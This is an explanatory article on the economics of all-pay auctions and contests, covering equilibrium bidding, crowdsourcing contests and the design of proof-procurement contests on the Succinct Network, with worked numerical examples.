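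Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011), in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, show how such a contest fits the auction model. An entrant with skill v who puts in effort e produces work of quality v × e. If the reward is worth 1, the entrant behaves like a bidder who values the prize at v and bids the quality of the work. Skill is treated as value, as it was for the lobbying firms with different costs.

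### Bidding without knowing the other values

Suppose n bidders have independent values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bidder knows its own value and how the others' values are distributed. A strategy is now a rule b(v) that gives a bid for each possible value v.

If everyone uses the same rising rule, a bidder who bids b(z) beats any rival whose value is below z. It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability z^(n−1), so a bidder with value v expects

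v × z^(n−1) − b(z)

In equilibrium the best choice must be z = v. Setting the slope to zero at that point gives b'(v) = (n − 1) × v^(n−1). A bidder with a value of zero bids nothing, so

b(v) = (n − 1)v^n / n

With this rule, the slope of the payoff is (n − 1) × z^(n−2) × (v − z). It is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above v, so no bidder gains by bidding as if their value were different.

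With two bidders, a bidder with value v bids v²/2. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32, wins 80% of the time and earns 0.32 on average. Against nine rivals, the same bidder would win only 13% of the time and bid about 0.10.

Rivals still cannot predict a bid, but only because they do not know the bidder's value. The bidder with the highest value always wins, whereas when the values are known to be 2 and 1, the bidder with the lower value wins a quarter of the time.

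If two bidders draw their values in this way and then learn each other's, the formulas for known values give average total bids of 0.278 and an average winner's value of 0.611. If the values stay private, these averages rise to 0.333 and 0.667. The bidders' combined profit averages one third in both cases, so the organiser receives the whole benefit of a better choice of winner. Morath and Münster, cited in Wasser's *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information* (2010), found more generally that private information raises average bids in the highest-bid-wins auction.

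### Why the total matches an ordinary auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the losers pay nothing. Each bidder does best by bidding its true value. A bidder with value v therefore wins with probability v^(n−1), and when it wins, it pays the highest rival value, which averages (n − 1)v/n. Its expected payment is the product, (n − 1)v^n/n, which equals its bid in the all-pay auction.

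This is an example of revenue equivalence. Let x(v) be the chance that a bidder with value v wins. A bidder whose value is slightly higher, by d, could copy its bid and earn d × x(v) more. In equilibrium the expected payoff therefore rises with v at the rate x(v). If a bidder with a value of zero earns nothing, then

expected payment = v × x(v) − (the integral of x(z) from 0 to v)

The payment depends only on the chances of winning. Any two auctions that give the prize to the bidder with the highest value therefore raise the same amount on average. In the uniform example, that amount is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or one third with two bidders.

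The ablest bidder is sure to win only if all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. Kirkegaard studies two bidders whose distributions have the same shape but different ranges. Suppose one draws its value uniformly from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2. By Kirkegaard's formulas, the stronger bidder bids as much with a value of 1 as the weaker bidder does with a value of about 0.71, so the stronger bidder can lose to a rival who values the prize less.

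Widening the stronger bidder's range from 1 to 2 also raises expected total bids from 0.33 to 0.43, whereas raising one bidder's value from 1 to 2 when values are known lowers the total from 1 to 0.75. Kirkegaard proves that when values are private, giving one of two otherwise equal bidders a small advantage makes both bid more on average.

### Drawing the winner by chance

Under the power formula with a finite r, the ablest bidder can lose. In the uniform example, revenue equivalence gives the cost of this exactly. Let W be the winner's average value. Since a bidder's payoff rises at the rate x(v), the bidders' combined payoff works out at 1 − W. The rest of the prize's value goes into bids, so

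total bids = 2W − 1

With two bidders, W is 2/3 and total bids are 1/3 when the highest bid wins. Under a coin toss, W is 1/2 and nobody bids. Every finite power lowers W below its maximum and reduces total bids by twice as much. The result can reverse when values are known. With values of 4 and 1, for example, the lottery contest raises more than the highest-bid-wins auction.

The bids themselves are hard to calculate. In a lottery contest between two bidders, the condition for a best bid is that

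the average of b(w) / (b(v) + b(w))² over the rival's possible values w = 1/v

The unknown rule b appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, and inside an average. In the lottery the size of every rival bid matters, whereas a bidder needs to know only how often its rivals bid less when the highest bid wins.

One simple case does have a formula. Suppose that each of two bidders has a high value H or a low value L, with equal probability. In equilibrium each bids the same fraction of its value:

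1/8 + (1/2) × H × L / (H + L)²

With values of 2 and 1, the fraction is 0.236, so the bids are 0.472 and 0.236. If the bidders knew each other's values, a bidder with a value of 2 would bid 0.5 against a rival with the same value and 0.444 against a rival with a value of 1, which also averages 0.472. In *Rent Seeking with Private Values*, Malueg and Yates (2004) found that this kind of contest is equally efficient with private and public information, and that the bidders are indifferent between the two.

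| Rule | Total bids, values known | Total bids, values private | Winner's average value, values known | Winner's average value, values private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 0.708 | 0.708 | 1.583 | 1.583 |
| Highest bid wins | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.625 | 1.75 |

In the highest-bid-wins auction, bidders with only two possible values still randomise, because a fixed bid would risk a tie that a slightly higher bid would break. Bidders stop randomising only when values vary continuously.

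Wasser shows that the exact match in the lottery depends on the two values being equally likely. Knowing each other's costs makes bidders spend more if low costs are more common than high ones, and less if they are rarer. In Wasser's numerical examples with continuous costs, the difference can be positive or negative but is always under 1% of average effort. Wasser also proves that with two bidders, a bidder with private costs never bids more than it would against a rival known to have the same costs.

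Economists have proved that equilibria exist in much more general cases. According to *Existence of Equilibrium in Tullock Contests*, Fey studied lottery contests with two bidders in 2008, and Ryvkin extended the existence result to many bidders and other win rules in 2010. In *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, Ewerhart and Quartieri (2019) prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, in fixed bids, when r is 1 or less and each bidder has a finite number of possible values. Every bidder who ever takes part expects a profit. The result requires that no bidder could turn out to be the only one with money to spend, because that bidder could win with any positive amount and would always prefer to bid a little less.

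Less is known when r is above 1. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) notes that an equilibrium exists if bidders can randomise, but that there was no general proof that one exists in fixed bids. It computes strategies for r of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, because no formula was known even for identical bidders and r of 1 or less.

Changing the assumptions can make the problem easier to solve. Gallice (2018), in *Rent-seeking contests with private valuations*, found a formula for bidders who know their own value but only the mean of the distribution of values. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) replaces the power formula with a cubic win rule, which makes the equilibrium bid linear in a bidder's cost. Average effort then depends only on the mean and variance of costs, so an organiser could predict it without knowing the whole distribution.

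### How much work do the losers duplicate?

An organiser who collects money benefits from every bid. A client who needs one logo benefits only from the best entry. In the uniform example with two entrants, the better one has a value of m with density 2m and produces work of quality m²/2. The average quality of the best entry is therefore

∫ 2m × m²/2 dm = 1/4, with m from 0 to 1

The two entries together are worth 1/3, so the losing entry accounts for 1/12, or a quarter of the total. More entrants raise both the best quality and the duplication:

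| Number of entrants | Total quality of all entries | Quality of the best entry | Quality of the losing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Chawla and colleagues prove that the best entry provides at least half the total quality of all entries if entrants draw their skills independently from the same continuous distribution and the highest quality wins. An ordinary auction in which only the chosen bidder works would produce a single piece of work with that same total quality, so the contest's best entry provides at least half as much quality as the auction would.

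For the proof, let t be the fraction of the population that is less able than a given entrant. This entrant wins with probability t^(n−1). It bids g × t^(n−1), where g is the average price it would pay after winning a second-price auction. Its work is the best entry when it wins and duplicated otherwise, so

best entry − losing entries = n × ∫ g × t^(n−1) × (2t^(n−1) − 1) dt, with t from 0 to 1

Without g, the integral equals 1/(n(2n − 1)), which is positive. Its negative part comes from the less able entrants, who are more likely to lose than to win. Since g rises with ability, including it gives more weight to the positive part, so the difference stays positive.

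These figures measure quality, not time. A less able entrant needs more effort to produce the same quality. In the two-entrant example, the entrants together put in effort worth half the reward, and the loser provides a third of that effort but a quarter of the quality.

A minimum standard can improve the best entry. Netflix, for example, offered a million dollars for a recommendation algorithm that beat its own by 10%. In the uniform example with two entrants, the best minimum is 1/3. Only entrants with a value above 0.58 then enter, and the average quality of the best entry rises from 1/4 to 1/3, even though a third of the time nobody enters. With ten entrants, the best minimum raises the average only from 0.450 to 0.455, because competition already pushes able entrants to work hard.

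Chawla and colleagues also find that dividing the reward by rank never improves the best entry in this model. They report that Topcoder gave two thirds to the winner and one third to the runner-up. In the uniform example with ten entrants, this split lowers the best quality from 0.45 to 0.35, because an entrant loses less by coming second. The result assumes that quality rises in proportion to effort. Moldovanu and Sela found that several prizes can be better for the total quality of all entries when each extra hour of work adds less than the one before.

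### Entrants who may not appear

People often plan to enter a contest and then fail to submit anything. Lewenberg, Lev and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Failures in All-Pay Auctions*, study this in a highest-bid-wins auction where everyone knows that the prize is worth 1 to each bidder. The bidders know how likely each of them is to take part, but not who will.

Suppose that each of two bidders takes part with probability p. A bid close to zero wins whenever the rival is absent, so it earns 1 − p. Every other bid must earn the same:

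(1 − p) + p × F(x) − x = 1 − p

This gives F(x) = x/p, so each bidder draws its bid evenly from 0 to p. If p is one half, a bidder who takes part expects a profit of 1/2, but would expect nothing if both bidders always appeared. Total bids average 0.25 and the highest bid averages 0.21, compared with 1 and 0.67 if both always appeared. Absences reduce duplication, but the organiser also receives much less work.

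Bidders who are less likely to take part bid more when they do. In an example with four bidders who take part with probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, the least likely to take part bids 0.52 on average when present, and the one who always takes part bids 0.21. The bidder who always takes part faces only rivals who are often absent, so its low bids win more often. Each bidder earns 1/12 on average when it takes part. Total bids average about 0.78, and the highest bid averages 0.49.

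Lewenberg and colleagues point out that bidders have a reason to appear unreliable, because their rivals then bid less. They also find that an organiser who needs only the best bid prefers two fully reliable bidders, with the rest as unreliable as possible. When all n bidders always appear and use the same strategy, the best bid averages n/(2n − 1), which falls from 0.67 with two bidders towards 0.50 as n grows. With private values, the best entry improves with each added entrant. A client who needs one piece of work therefore gains from inviting more entrants if it is trying to find the most able one, but not if it knows they are all equally able.

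### When is duplicated work useful?

A second correct answer usually adds nothing, so the effort behind it is wasted. But sometimes the client can use losing entries, for example by combining several machine-learning classifiers into a better one or by learning from the variety of designs submitted. If the client gets a fraction a of the usual value from a losing entry, the two-entrant contest is worth 1/4 + a/12. This equals the 1/3 from an ordinary auction only if a = 1, meaning that losing work is as useful as winning work.

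Duplication also helps when quality depends partly on luck, as in Fu and Lu's research contests, where each independent trial might produce the best idea. Chawla and colleagues assume that skill and effort determine quality exactly, so their model leaves out this benefit.

Data collection is another task where every contribution can count, for example when people's phones record traffic or noise in different parts of a city. In *Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests*, Luo, Kanhere and colleagues (2017) recommend a lottery for such tasks because it encourages weaker contributors to take part. They also let the prize depend on how much the winner contributed, so that extra work raises both the chance of winning and the amount won.

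In their main example, two workers have private costs between 1 and 2 per unit of effort, with every cost in this range equally likely. A worker's contribution is the square root of its effort, and its chance of winning is its share of all contributions. If the organiser values each unit contributed at 1, it should choose prizes that lead a worker with cost c to contribute

1 / (4c − 2)

The most able worker then contributes 1/2 and the least able 1/6. The paper's method gives a prize of about 0.51 if the most able worker wins and 0.14 if the least able wins. The workers' contributions do not depend on how many rivals they have, because the organiser adjusts the prizes to the number of workers.

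Luo and colleagues report that the organiser's profit (the value of all contributions minus the prize) is about 3.5 times as high as with the best fixed prize. Their formulas for contributions and prizes imply a slightly lower ratio of about 3.2, with profit rising from 0.085 to 0.275.

The organiser could achieve most of this gain with a fixed prize. In the same example, it would earn a profit of 0.266 by giving a fixed prize of 0.266 to the worker who contributed most. The fixed-prize lottery does badly because it gives workers little reason to contribute more. With the variable prize, however, the least able worker still contributes 1/6, whereas that worker would contribute nothing if the largest contribution always won. The variable prize therefore suits an organiser who needs data from many people or places.

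A companion paper, *Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2018), considers workers who draw their abilities from different distributions, with the prize going to whoever makes the most effort. Revenue equivalence fails here. The paper proposes announcing a separate prize schedule for each worker, which removes the effect of these differences on bidding. This requires the organiser to know each worker's distribution, and workers might object to different rewards for the same contribution.

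### Steering workers among several contests

On a real platform, workers choose which contests to enter as well as how hard to work. Suppose four equal workers can each enter one of two lottery contests, both with a prize worth v. If two enter each contest, each pair spends a combined v/2, so the four spend v in total. If three enter one contest and the fourth enters the other, the three spend a combined 2v/3 and the fourth wins without any effort.

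In *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026) study how a platform could recommend contests to its workers. The platform wants to maximize total effort, on the assumption that losing entries are useful too. Workers want to avoid regret, the extra payoff they could have had by choosing differently while everyone else made the same choices.

Their method ranks the workers and places them one at a time, each in the contest that offers it the highest payoff given the earlier placements. Ranking workers by value leaves none of them with regret if the contests are lotteries, each worker enters only one, and each values all the prizes equally. If the workers are also identical and there are at least twice as many workers as contests, the result maximises total effort. With fewer workers, avoiding regret can conflict with maximising total effort.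 For example, three identical workers would split between two contests and spend v/2 in total, but would spend 2v/3 if they all entered the same one.

No simple ranking works well when workers differ in skills, costs and the power applied to their effort. Thach and colleagues therefore use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to write the ranking rule. The model proposes short programs that give each worker a score, a search procedure tests them on 50 small examples, and the model revises the best ones. It does not bid, do the tasks or judge the entries, and the platform's staff can read and change the code it writes.

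The table gives median results for 30 workers and three contests, over 1,000 simulated cases of each kind. The regret reported is the highest among the workers.

| Method | Total effort, simple lotteries | Regret, simple lotteries | Total effort, varied workers | Regret, varied workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers keep switching to their best contest | 45.3 | 0 | 51.1 | 1.72 |
| Place workers in list order | 44.7 | 0.37 | 54.5 | 1.77 |
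| Place workers by the language model's scores | 45.1 | 0.07 | 56.0 | 0.64 |

The scores help most in the harder problem, where they cut regret by more than half. They raise total effort by only about 3% over list order. With five contests instead of three, neither of the two selected scoring programs beat repeated switching on both effort and regret.

Some of the programs also use a worker's position in the list to calculate that worker's score, so renumbering the same workers can change the recommendations. Thach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they tested the method only on simulated workers who follow the theory. Since people in laboratory lotteries usually bid well above the equilibrium, the effort and regret on a real platform could be quite different from those in the simulations.

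## How can an all-pay auction assign a task to one bidder?

In a crowdsourcing contest, every entrant does the work even if the client needs only one result. A procurement contest avoids this duplication. Bidders pay money for a chance to do the task, and the organiser chooses one of them. Only that bidder does the work and collects the reward, and the others lose their bids.

The best-documented design is the "proof contest", which Uma Roy, John Guibas and colleagues proposed in a 2024 whitepaper for the Succinct Network. The network is an online marketplace where software developers buy cryptographic proofs from computer operators called provers. A proof is a short piece of data showing that a computer ran a program correctly. It takes a lot of computing to produce but very little to check, so a buyer can pay a stranger on delivery without trusting them.

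According to Succinct, proving the activity of a single large transaction-processing system can take hundreds of graphics processors. At that scale, having several provers do the same job is expensive.

### From request to payment

Garimidi and colleagues describe a variation on the whitepaper's mechanism. With the deadline and deposit that Succinct's own design includes, it works as follows:

1. The buyer posts a reward F for the proof and sets a deadline.
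2. Each prover submits a bid, which it pays immediately and cannot recover.
3. The network draws one prover at random, and a higher bid gives a better chance.
4. The chosen prover computes the proof, while the others are free to work on something else.
5. The network checks the proof and pays the prover F.
6. If the prover misses the deadline, it receives nothing and loses some or all of its deposit.

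Garimidi and colleagues use the lottery rule, r = 1. *Succinct Network explained in 3 Difficulty Levels*, an independent guide, gives a more general version in which the network raises bids to an adjustable power. *On Ethereum Prover Market Design* (Bahrani and Neuder, 2025) calls the whitepaper's rule proportional, which corresponds to r = 1. The calculations below use r = 1 unless otherwise noted.

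### Why not hold a race?

A network could instead let provers race, as Bitcoin's miners do, and pay whoever finishes first. But several provers may then work on the same request while nobody works on another.

Suppose that two provers each pick one of two requests at random. Half the time they pick different requests and complete both. Otherwise they pick the same one and complete only one. They therefore complete

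1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5

requests on average, whereas a contest that gives each request to a different prover completes both. Jade Of Wallstreet, in *Succinct Explained Like You’re 5 (But Smart Enough for Crypto)*, uses the same example but calls the gain 25%. Going from 1.5 to 2 is an increase of a third.

The gap is wider in larger markets. Ten provers who choose at random among ten requests complete about 6.5 of them on average, and when there are equally many provers and requests, the share completed approaches 63% as the market grows. These figures assume that provers cannot see which requests others have already started. If they could, they would avoid those requests.

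A race does have one advantage over a procurement contest, in which the buyer depends on a single prover. If the first prover in a race fails, a second may still deliver.

Payment on delivery also creates a risk that someone will copy a finished proof and claim the reward. According to IQ.wiki's *Succinct*, the network's proving software prevents this by embedding the prover's address in the proof.

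### Why the network burns the bids

Garimidi and colleagues point out that if the bids went to the buyer, who is paying for the work, a buyer who was also a prover could make a huge fake bid and collect the other provers' money. Anyone can join the network as a buyer or a prover, and nothing stops one person from being both.

For example, suppose a buyer posts a reward of 10 and the real provers bid 2.67 in total. The buyer secretly enters as a prover and bids 1,000. If the bids go to the buyer, this bid costs nothing, because the buyer is paying itself. The buyer wins the draw 99.7% of the time, and then it also keeps the reward. The real provers lose their 2.67 and almost never get any work.

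The network therefore burns the bids, which means that it permanently destroys the money. A fake bid of 1,000 then costs the buyer 1,000.

Burning digital currency wastes less than duplicating a proof, which uses electricity and computing time. Destroying a unit of currency uses almost no resources and slightly increases everyone else's share of the total, so most of the bidders' loss is a transfer to other holders of the currency.

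The buyer still bears a cost, because the reward it posts must cover the bids as well as the work. If provers could trust the organiser not to bid, it could keep the bids. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) analyses a version in which the organiser subtracts each prover's bid from that prover's payment. In the example, this would reduce the organiser's net cost from 10 to 7.33.

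### How a prover's cost becomes its value

Suppose that computing the proof costs prover i an amount c_i. If the network chooses it with probability p_i, the prover receives F and pays c_i with that probability, but it pays its bid in every case. Its expected payoff is

u_i = p_i × F − p_i × c_i − b_i = p_i × (F − c_i) − b_i

This is the payoff of a bidder in an ordinary all-pay auction whose value for the prize is

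v_i = F − c_i

A prover whose cost is F or more gains nothing from winning, so it does not bid. The earlier results for bidders with different values apply unchanged to the other provers.

In lobbying and Bitcoin mining, a bidder pays its cost on every unit of the bid, so the value of the prize is divided by that cost. In a procurement contest, the prover pays its cost only once, after winning, so the cost is subtracted from the reward. Doubling Bitcoin's block reward doubles the prize for every miner and leaves their shares of the computing power the same, but a higher procurement reward brings the provers' values closer together in relative terms. Provers with costs of 4 and 7 have values of 6 and 3 if the reward is 10, and 16 and 13 if it is 20.

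### A worked example

Suppose that the reward is 10 and three provers, A, B and C, have costs of 4, 6 and 7. Their values are 6, 4 and 3. By the threshold formula for lottery contests, the bids total

v* = 2 / (1/6 + 1/4 + 1/3) = 8/3 ≈ 2.67

and each prover's chance of winning is 1 − v*/v_i:

| Prover | Cost | Value | Chance of winning | Bid | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5/9 | 1.48 | 1.85 |
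| B | 6 | 4 | 3/9 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 1/9 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The expected cost of the work is

5/9 × 4 + 3/9 × 6 + 1/9 × 7 = 5

On average, then, 5 of the buyer's 10 pays for computing, the network burns 2.67 and the provers keep 2.33 as profit.

The work would cost only 4 if A always did it. Succinct accepts this loss of efficiency to keep a broad set of provers, according to *Market Structure*, a page of its 2025 documentation. If the cheapest prover won every time, the others might leave. The remaining prover could then charge monopoly prices, have little reason to cut its costs, and leave buyers with no alternative if it failed, according to a 2026 paper by Garimidi and colleagues.

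Garimidi and colleagues also limit how inefficient the work can become. By the 75% limit for lottery contests, the winner's average value is at least 3/4 × (F − c), where c is the lowest cost. Subtracting this from F gives

expected cost of the work ≤ (F + 3c)/4

With F = 10 and c = 4, the limit is 5.5. Costs come close to this limit when A faces many rivals who each have a cost of 7, halfway between A's cost and the reward.

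### If the highest bid wins

Succinct has also described a different rule from the whitepaper's draw. In *Proof Lifecycle*, another page from 2025, provers bid from their deposits and the network selects the highest bidder or bidders.

With one winner, this is the highest-bid-wins auction with values of 6, 4 and 3. C never bids, because its value is below B's. A draws its bid evenly from between 0 and 4, and B stays out a third of the time and otherwise does the same. Total bids average

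(4/2) × (1 + 4/6) = 3.33

A wins only two thirds of the time, although it has the lowest cost and the rule involves no random draw. B does the work in the remaining third, so the expected cost is 4.67, slightly less than the 5 in the lottery contest. However, the network burns more money and only two provers take part.

### Using the reward to attract more provers

A buyer who knows the provers' costs can choose how many take part by setting the reward, F. If F is between 4 and 6, only A can make a profit, and it can win with a tiny bid. B joins when F rises above 6. C joins when its value, F − 7, exceeds the total that A and B would bid without it, which happens when F rises above 7 + √3, or about 8.73.

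The table shows how the lottery contest changes with the reward:

| Reward | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | Bids burned | Expected cost of the work | Provers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 4.50 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.67 | 5.00 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 9.49 | 5.46 | 5.06 |
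| 100 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 62.88 | 5.63 | 31.49 |

Garimidi and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that, with n provers, each prover's chance of getting the task approaches 1/n as the reward grows. But raising the reward is an expensive way to make the chances more equal. When the reward doubles from 10 to 20, the network burns 6.8 of the extra 10, and C's average profit rises by only 0.9.

The method fails altogether when the highest bid wins. At a reward of 20, C still never bids, A wins 56% of the time, and the network burns 13.1. The provers' combined profit stays at 2, the difference between A's and B's costs, however high the reward is.

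With a lower power of r = 0.5 and a reward of 10, the three provers would win with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, almost the same as at r = 1 with a reward of 20, but the network would burn only about 1.5 instead of 9.5. However, with a power below 1, provers gain by splitting their bids among several identities, which is hard to prevent in a network that anyone can join.

A prover may also earn too little from the contest to stay in business. At a reward of 10, C earns an average of 0.04 per contest before the fixed cost of its hardware, which the model leaves out. Its income is uneven, since it loses 0.30 in eight contests out of nine and gains 2.70 in the other. After 650 contests, it would still have roughly a one-in-six chance of an overall loss.

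According to IQ.wiki, the whitepaper addresses such risks with proving pools, groups of small provers who bid together and share the rewards. Pools can make their members' income steadier, but they also reduce competition. If B and C formed a pool and B did all its work, the pool would win 40% of the time and earn 0.64 on average, a third more than the 0.48 they earn separately. A would also earn more, because it would face one rival instead of two.

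All these figures assume that provers know one another's costs and bid as the theory predicts. Garimidi and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that provers can learn about their rivals when a network repeats its auctions and publishes the bids. The second assumption is weaker, because average bids in the laboratory lotteries Sheremeta reviewed were 72% above the prediction. If all three provers overbid by that much at a reward of 10, their chances of winning would not change, but B and C would lose money on average. Professional operators with bidding software might bid closer to the prediction than laboratory subjects did, but nobody has tested them in this contest.

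### Making sure that the work arrives

Once the network has chosen a prover, the bid no longer affects what that prover does, because the prover pays it whether or not it delivers the proof. For example, B gains 4 by delivering, since it receives 10 and pays 6 for the computing. If B would also lose a deposit of 50 by failing, it is 54 better off delivering. Anyone who wanted to bribe B to withhold the proof would have to offer more than 54.

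*Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2026) explains why somebody might pay such a bribe. A false proof would fail the check, but a dishonest prover can turn off its machines. If a blockchain cannot continue without the proof, the delay might be worth a lot to a trader or a rival operator.

The harm from a missing proof can far exceed the cost of producing the proof. Garimidi and colleagues (2026) put the cost of proving one block of Ethereum transactions at about 5 cents. Bahrani and Neuder mention a block from July 2025 that was worth 212 ether, Ethereum's currency, to the operator who proposed it. A deposit that is large compared with the cost of the work could therefore still be too small to prevent sabotage.

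Bahrani and Neuder suggest treating the deposit as insurance, with the buyer receiving it if the prover fails. If the proof is worth 200 to the buyer and the reward is 10, the buyer gains 190 when the proof arrives, so a deposit of 190 would leave the buyer equally well off when it doesn't. But large deposits exclude small provers. Bahrani and Neuder doubt that a market could attract a broad set of provers if each had to deposit around a million dollars. They note that the whitepaper does not specify how large the deposit should be.

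The win rule also affects how easily a saboteur can get the job. Suppose A, B and C bid 2.67 in total in the lottery contest. A saboteur who bids 4 gets the job 60% of the time, and would have to bid 24 to get it 90% of the time. When the highest bid wins, none of the three ever bids more than 4, so a saboteur could guarantee a win by bidding just over 4. The random draw therefore gives some protection, although a saboteur with enough money can still win most of the time.

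Payment on delivery also depends on a reliable check. In October 2026, Succinct fixed a flaw in its checking software, according to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026). Some versions could accept a proof of an invalid computation if a malicious prover misreported the dimensions of its data. Such a flaw might let a prover collect the reward without doing the work correctly and without risking its deposit, because the network would treat the job as complete.

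### What Succinct has built

The network Succinct launched does not use an all-pay auction. Kulkarni, one of the whitepaper's authors, announced in *Introducing the Succinct Network Architecture and the $PROVE Token* that the first version would use a simple reverse auction, in which provers state the payment they want and the lowest bid wins. He added that the network could move to proof contests over time, but gave no date or condition for the change. Succinct's *Auction Walkthrough*, a documentation page from July 2025, repeats this plan.

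The full network opened in August 2025, eight months after the whitepaper, as The Daily Hodl (2025) reported. By then provers had completed more than five million proofs for blockchain projects.

Succinct's 2026 documentation now uses the name "proof contests" for the reverse auction. *Proof Contests* gives an example in PROVE, the network's currency. Alice wants a proof within ten minutes and will pay up to 100, plus a small fixed fee. She accepts bids only from provers with a deposit of at least 200. Bob and Charlie qualify, but Don, who has deposited only 100, does not. Bob asks for 60 and Charlie for 70, so Bob gets the job.

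If Bob delivers on time, the network's treasury gets 0.6 of Alice's payment of 60, the people who contributed to Bob's deposit get 6, and Bob gets 53.4. If he is late, the network cancels the request and takes money from his deposit, and Alice can try again with other provers. Charlie lost but pays nothing, so this is not an all-pay auction.

In the whitepaper's contest, a bid is a payment by the prover, and a higher bid improves its chances. In the 2026 version, a bid is instead the price the prover asks for, and the lowest bid wins. If A, B and C had costs of 4, 6 and 7, A could always cover its cost while asking for less than 6, which B and C could not match without a loss, so A would get every job it had the capacity to do.

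Neither the page that describes this example nor Succinct's *Protocol Architecture* still mentions a later move to the all-pay design. *Protocol Architecture* defines proof contests as auctions in which provers compete to offer the lowest price. Succinct still lists the original paper on its *Whitepapers* page, so the same name now covers two mechanisms. Bahrani and colleagues describe Succinct as posting a fixed prize and "in effect running a Tullock contest", which fits the whitepaper but not the auction in the 2026 documentation.

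Succinct's description of its provers has changed too. Its 2025 page on market structure emphasised people with spare computers and cheap electricity, who could join through pools. In its 2026 *Introduction* for provers, Succinct says the network is for experienced operators and expects competitive provers to need a cluster of powerful graphics processors. An auction that always favours the lowest price gives less efficient provers little reason to join, but the cost of the hardware could explain the change equally well.

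Buyers can also avoid the competition that the contest was meant to maintain. Kulkarni explains that a customer who needs especially reliable service can make a private agreement with a prover and then allow only that prover to bid.

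## How does it compare with other ways of assigning tasks?

A reverse auction gives all the work to the cheapest bidder and lets every bidder avoid a loss. The all-pay procurement contest costs more and exposes bidders to losses, but it spreads the work without rewarding bidders for using false identities. Garimidi and colleagues have designed mechanisms that spread the work and protect bidders from losses, but bidders can exploit these mechanisms by entering several times.

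If provers A, B and C have costs of 4, 6 and 7, the procurement contest with a reward of 10 assigns them the task 56%, 33% and 11% of the time, and the work costs 5 on average.

### Should the cheapest bidder do all the work?

If the winner of a reverse auction receives the second-lowest price, each prover does best by stating its true cost, so A does the work at a cost of 4 and receives 6. A prover that never asks for less than its cost cannot lose money. Bidding under a false identity does not help, because a second bid from A could lower the price it receives but never raise it.

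Spreading the work can keep the buyer from later depending on a single supplier, which might charge monopoly prices or fail. Garimidi and colleagues (2026) add that a dominant prover can undercut any newcomer, and that a buyer whose needs change may want provers with other specialities. They also cite Nakabayashi's study of public contracts reserved for small businesses, which found that without these contracts, 40% fewer small businesses would take part and weaker competition would raise the government's costs.

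*Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) studies traders who find profitable trades on Ethereum and bid to have them carried out. When the highest bidder takes everything, traders gain nothing by submitting copies of their own entries, but a trader who is consistently slightly better than its rivals can collect nearly all the rewards. In one type of trading, eleven traders accounted for more than 80% of the volume. The auction may have caused this concentration, but so may large traders' better information and greater capital.

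Spreading the work has an immediate cost, which in the example is the increase from 4 to 5. Bahrani and Neuder question whether Ethereum needs a broad market of provers. One honest prover is enough to produce a proof that everyone can check with little computation, so a few reliable cloud companies might be sufficient. Garimidi and colleagues acknowledge that blockchain designers often take the benefits of decentralisation for granted. Their models cover a single auction, so they do not test whether spreading the work keeps more provers in business.

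### How the power affects false identities

Suppose that a bidder splits a bid of b into k equal parts and submits each under a different identity. It still pays b in total, but its combined weight in the power formula becomes

k × (b/k)^r = k^(1−r) × b^r

Splitting therefore increases the bidder's weight if r is below 1, makes no difference at r = 1, and reduces it if r is above 1.

At r = 0.5, a bidder can double its weight by splitting its bid across four identities. With a reward of 10, C could raise its chance of getting the task from 0.26 to 0.42 this way without bidding more in total. If new identities are free, every prover has a reason to keep splitting its bid.

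At r = 0, every identity has the same chance, whatever it bids. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on rewarding people who improve on the best result in an open challenge, analyses a prize P shared equally among everyone who qualifies. If c rivals qualify, an entrant who qualifies under j identities instead of one raises their payoff from P/(c + 1) to jP/(c + j). Against three rivals, using three identities raises the entrant's share from a quarter to a half.

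When r is above 1, splitting a bid lowers a bidder's chance of winning, but separate bidders can improve their chances by pooling their money. Suppose r = 2 and two provers bid 1 each against a rival's bid of 2. Together they win a third of the time. If they submit a single bid of 2, they win half the time.

Splitting or pooling the same money leaves everyone's chances unchanged only at r = 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) describes the same pattern in rules for sharing rewards among miners. Shares proportional to the square of computing power are Sybil-proof, shares proportional to its square root are collusion-proof, and shares proportional to computing power itself are both. Pools can still profit at r = 1 by bidding less in total, as B and C would if they stopped competing with each other.

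### What the lottery contest guarantees

A lottery contest sometimes chooses a weaker bidder, but a result by Johari and Tsitsiklis limits how much value this can lose. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, they prove that when users pay for shares of a congested network link, their total benefit is at least 3/4 of the maximum. The guarantee also holds when users pay separately for each link in a larger network.

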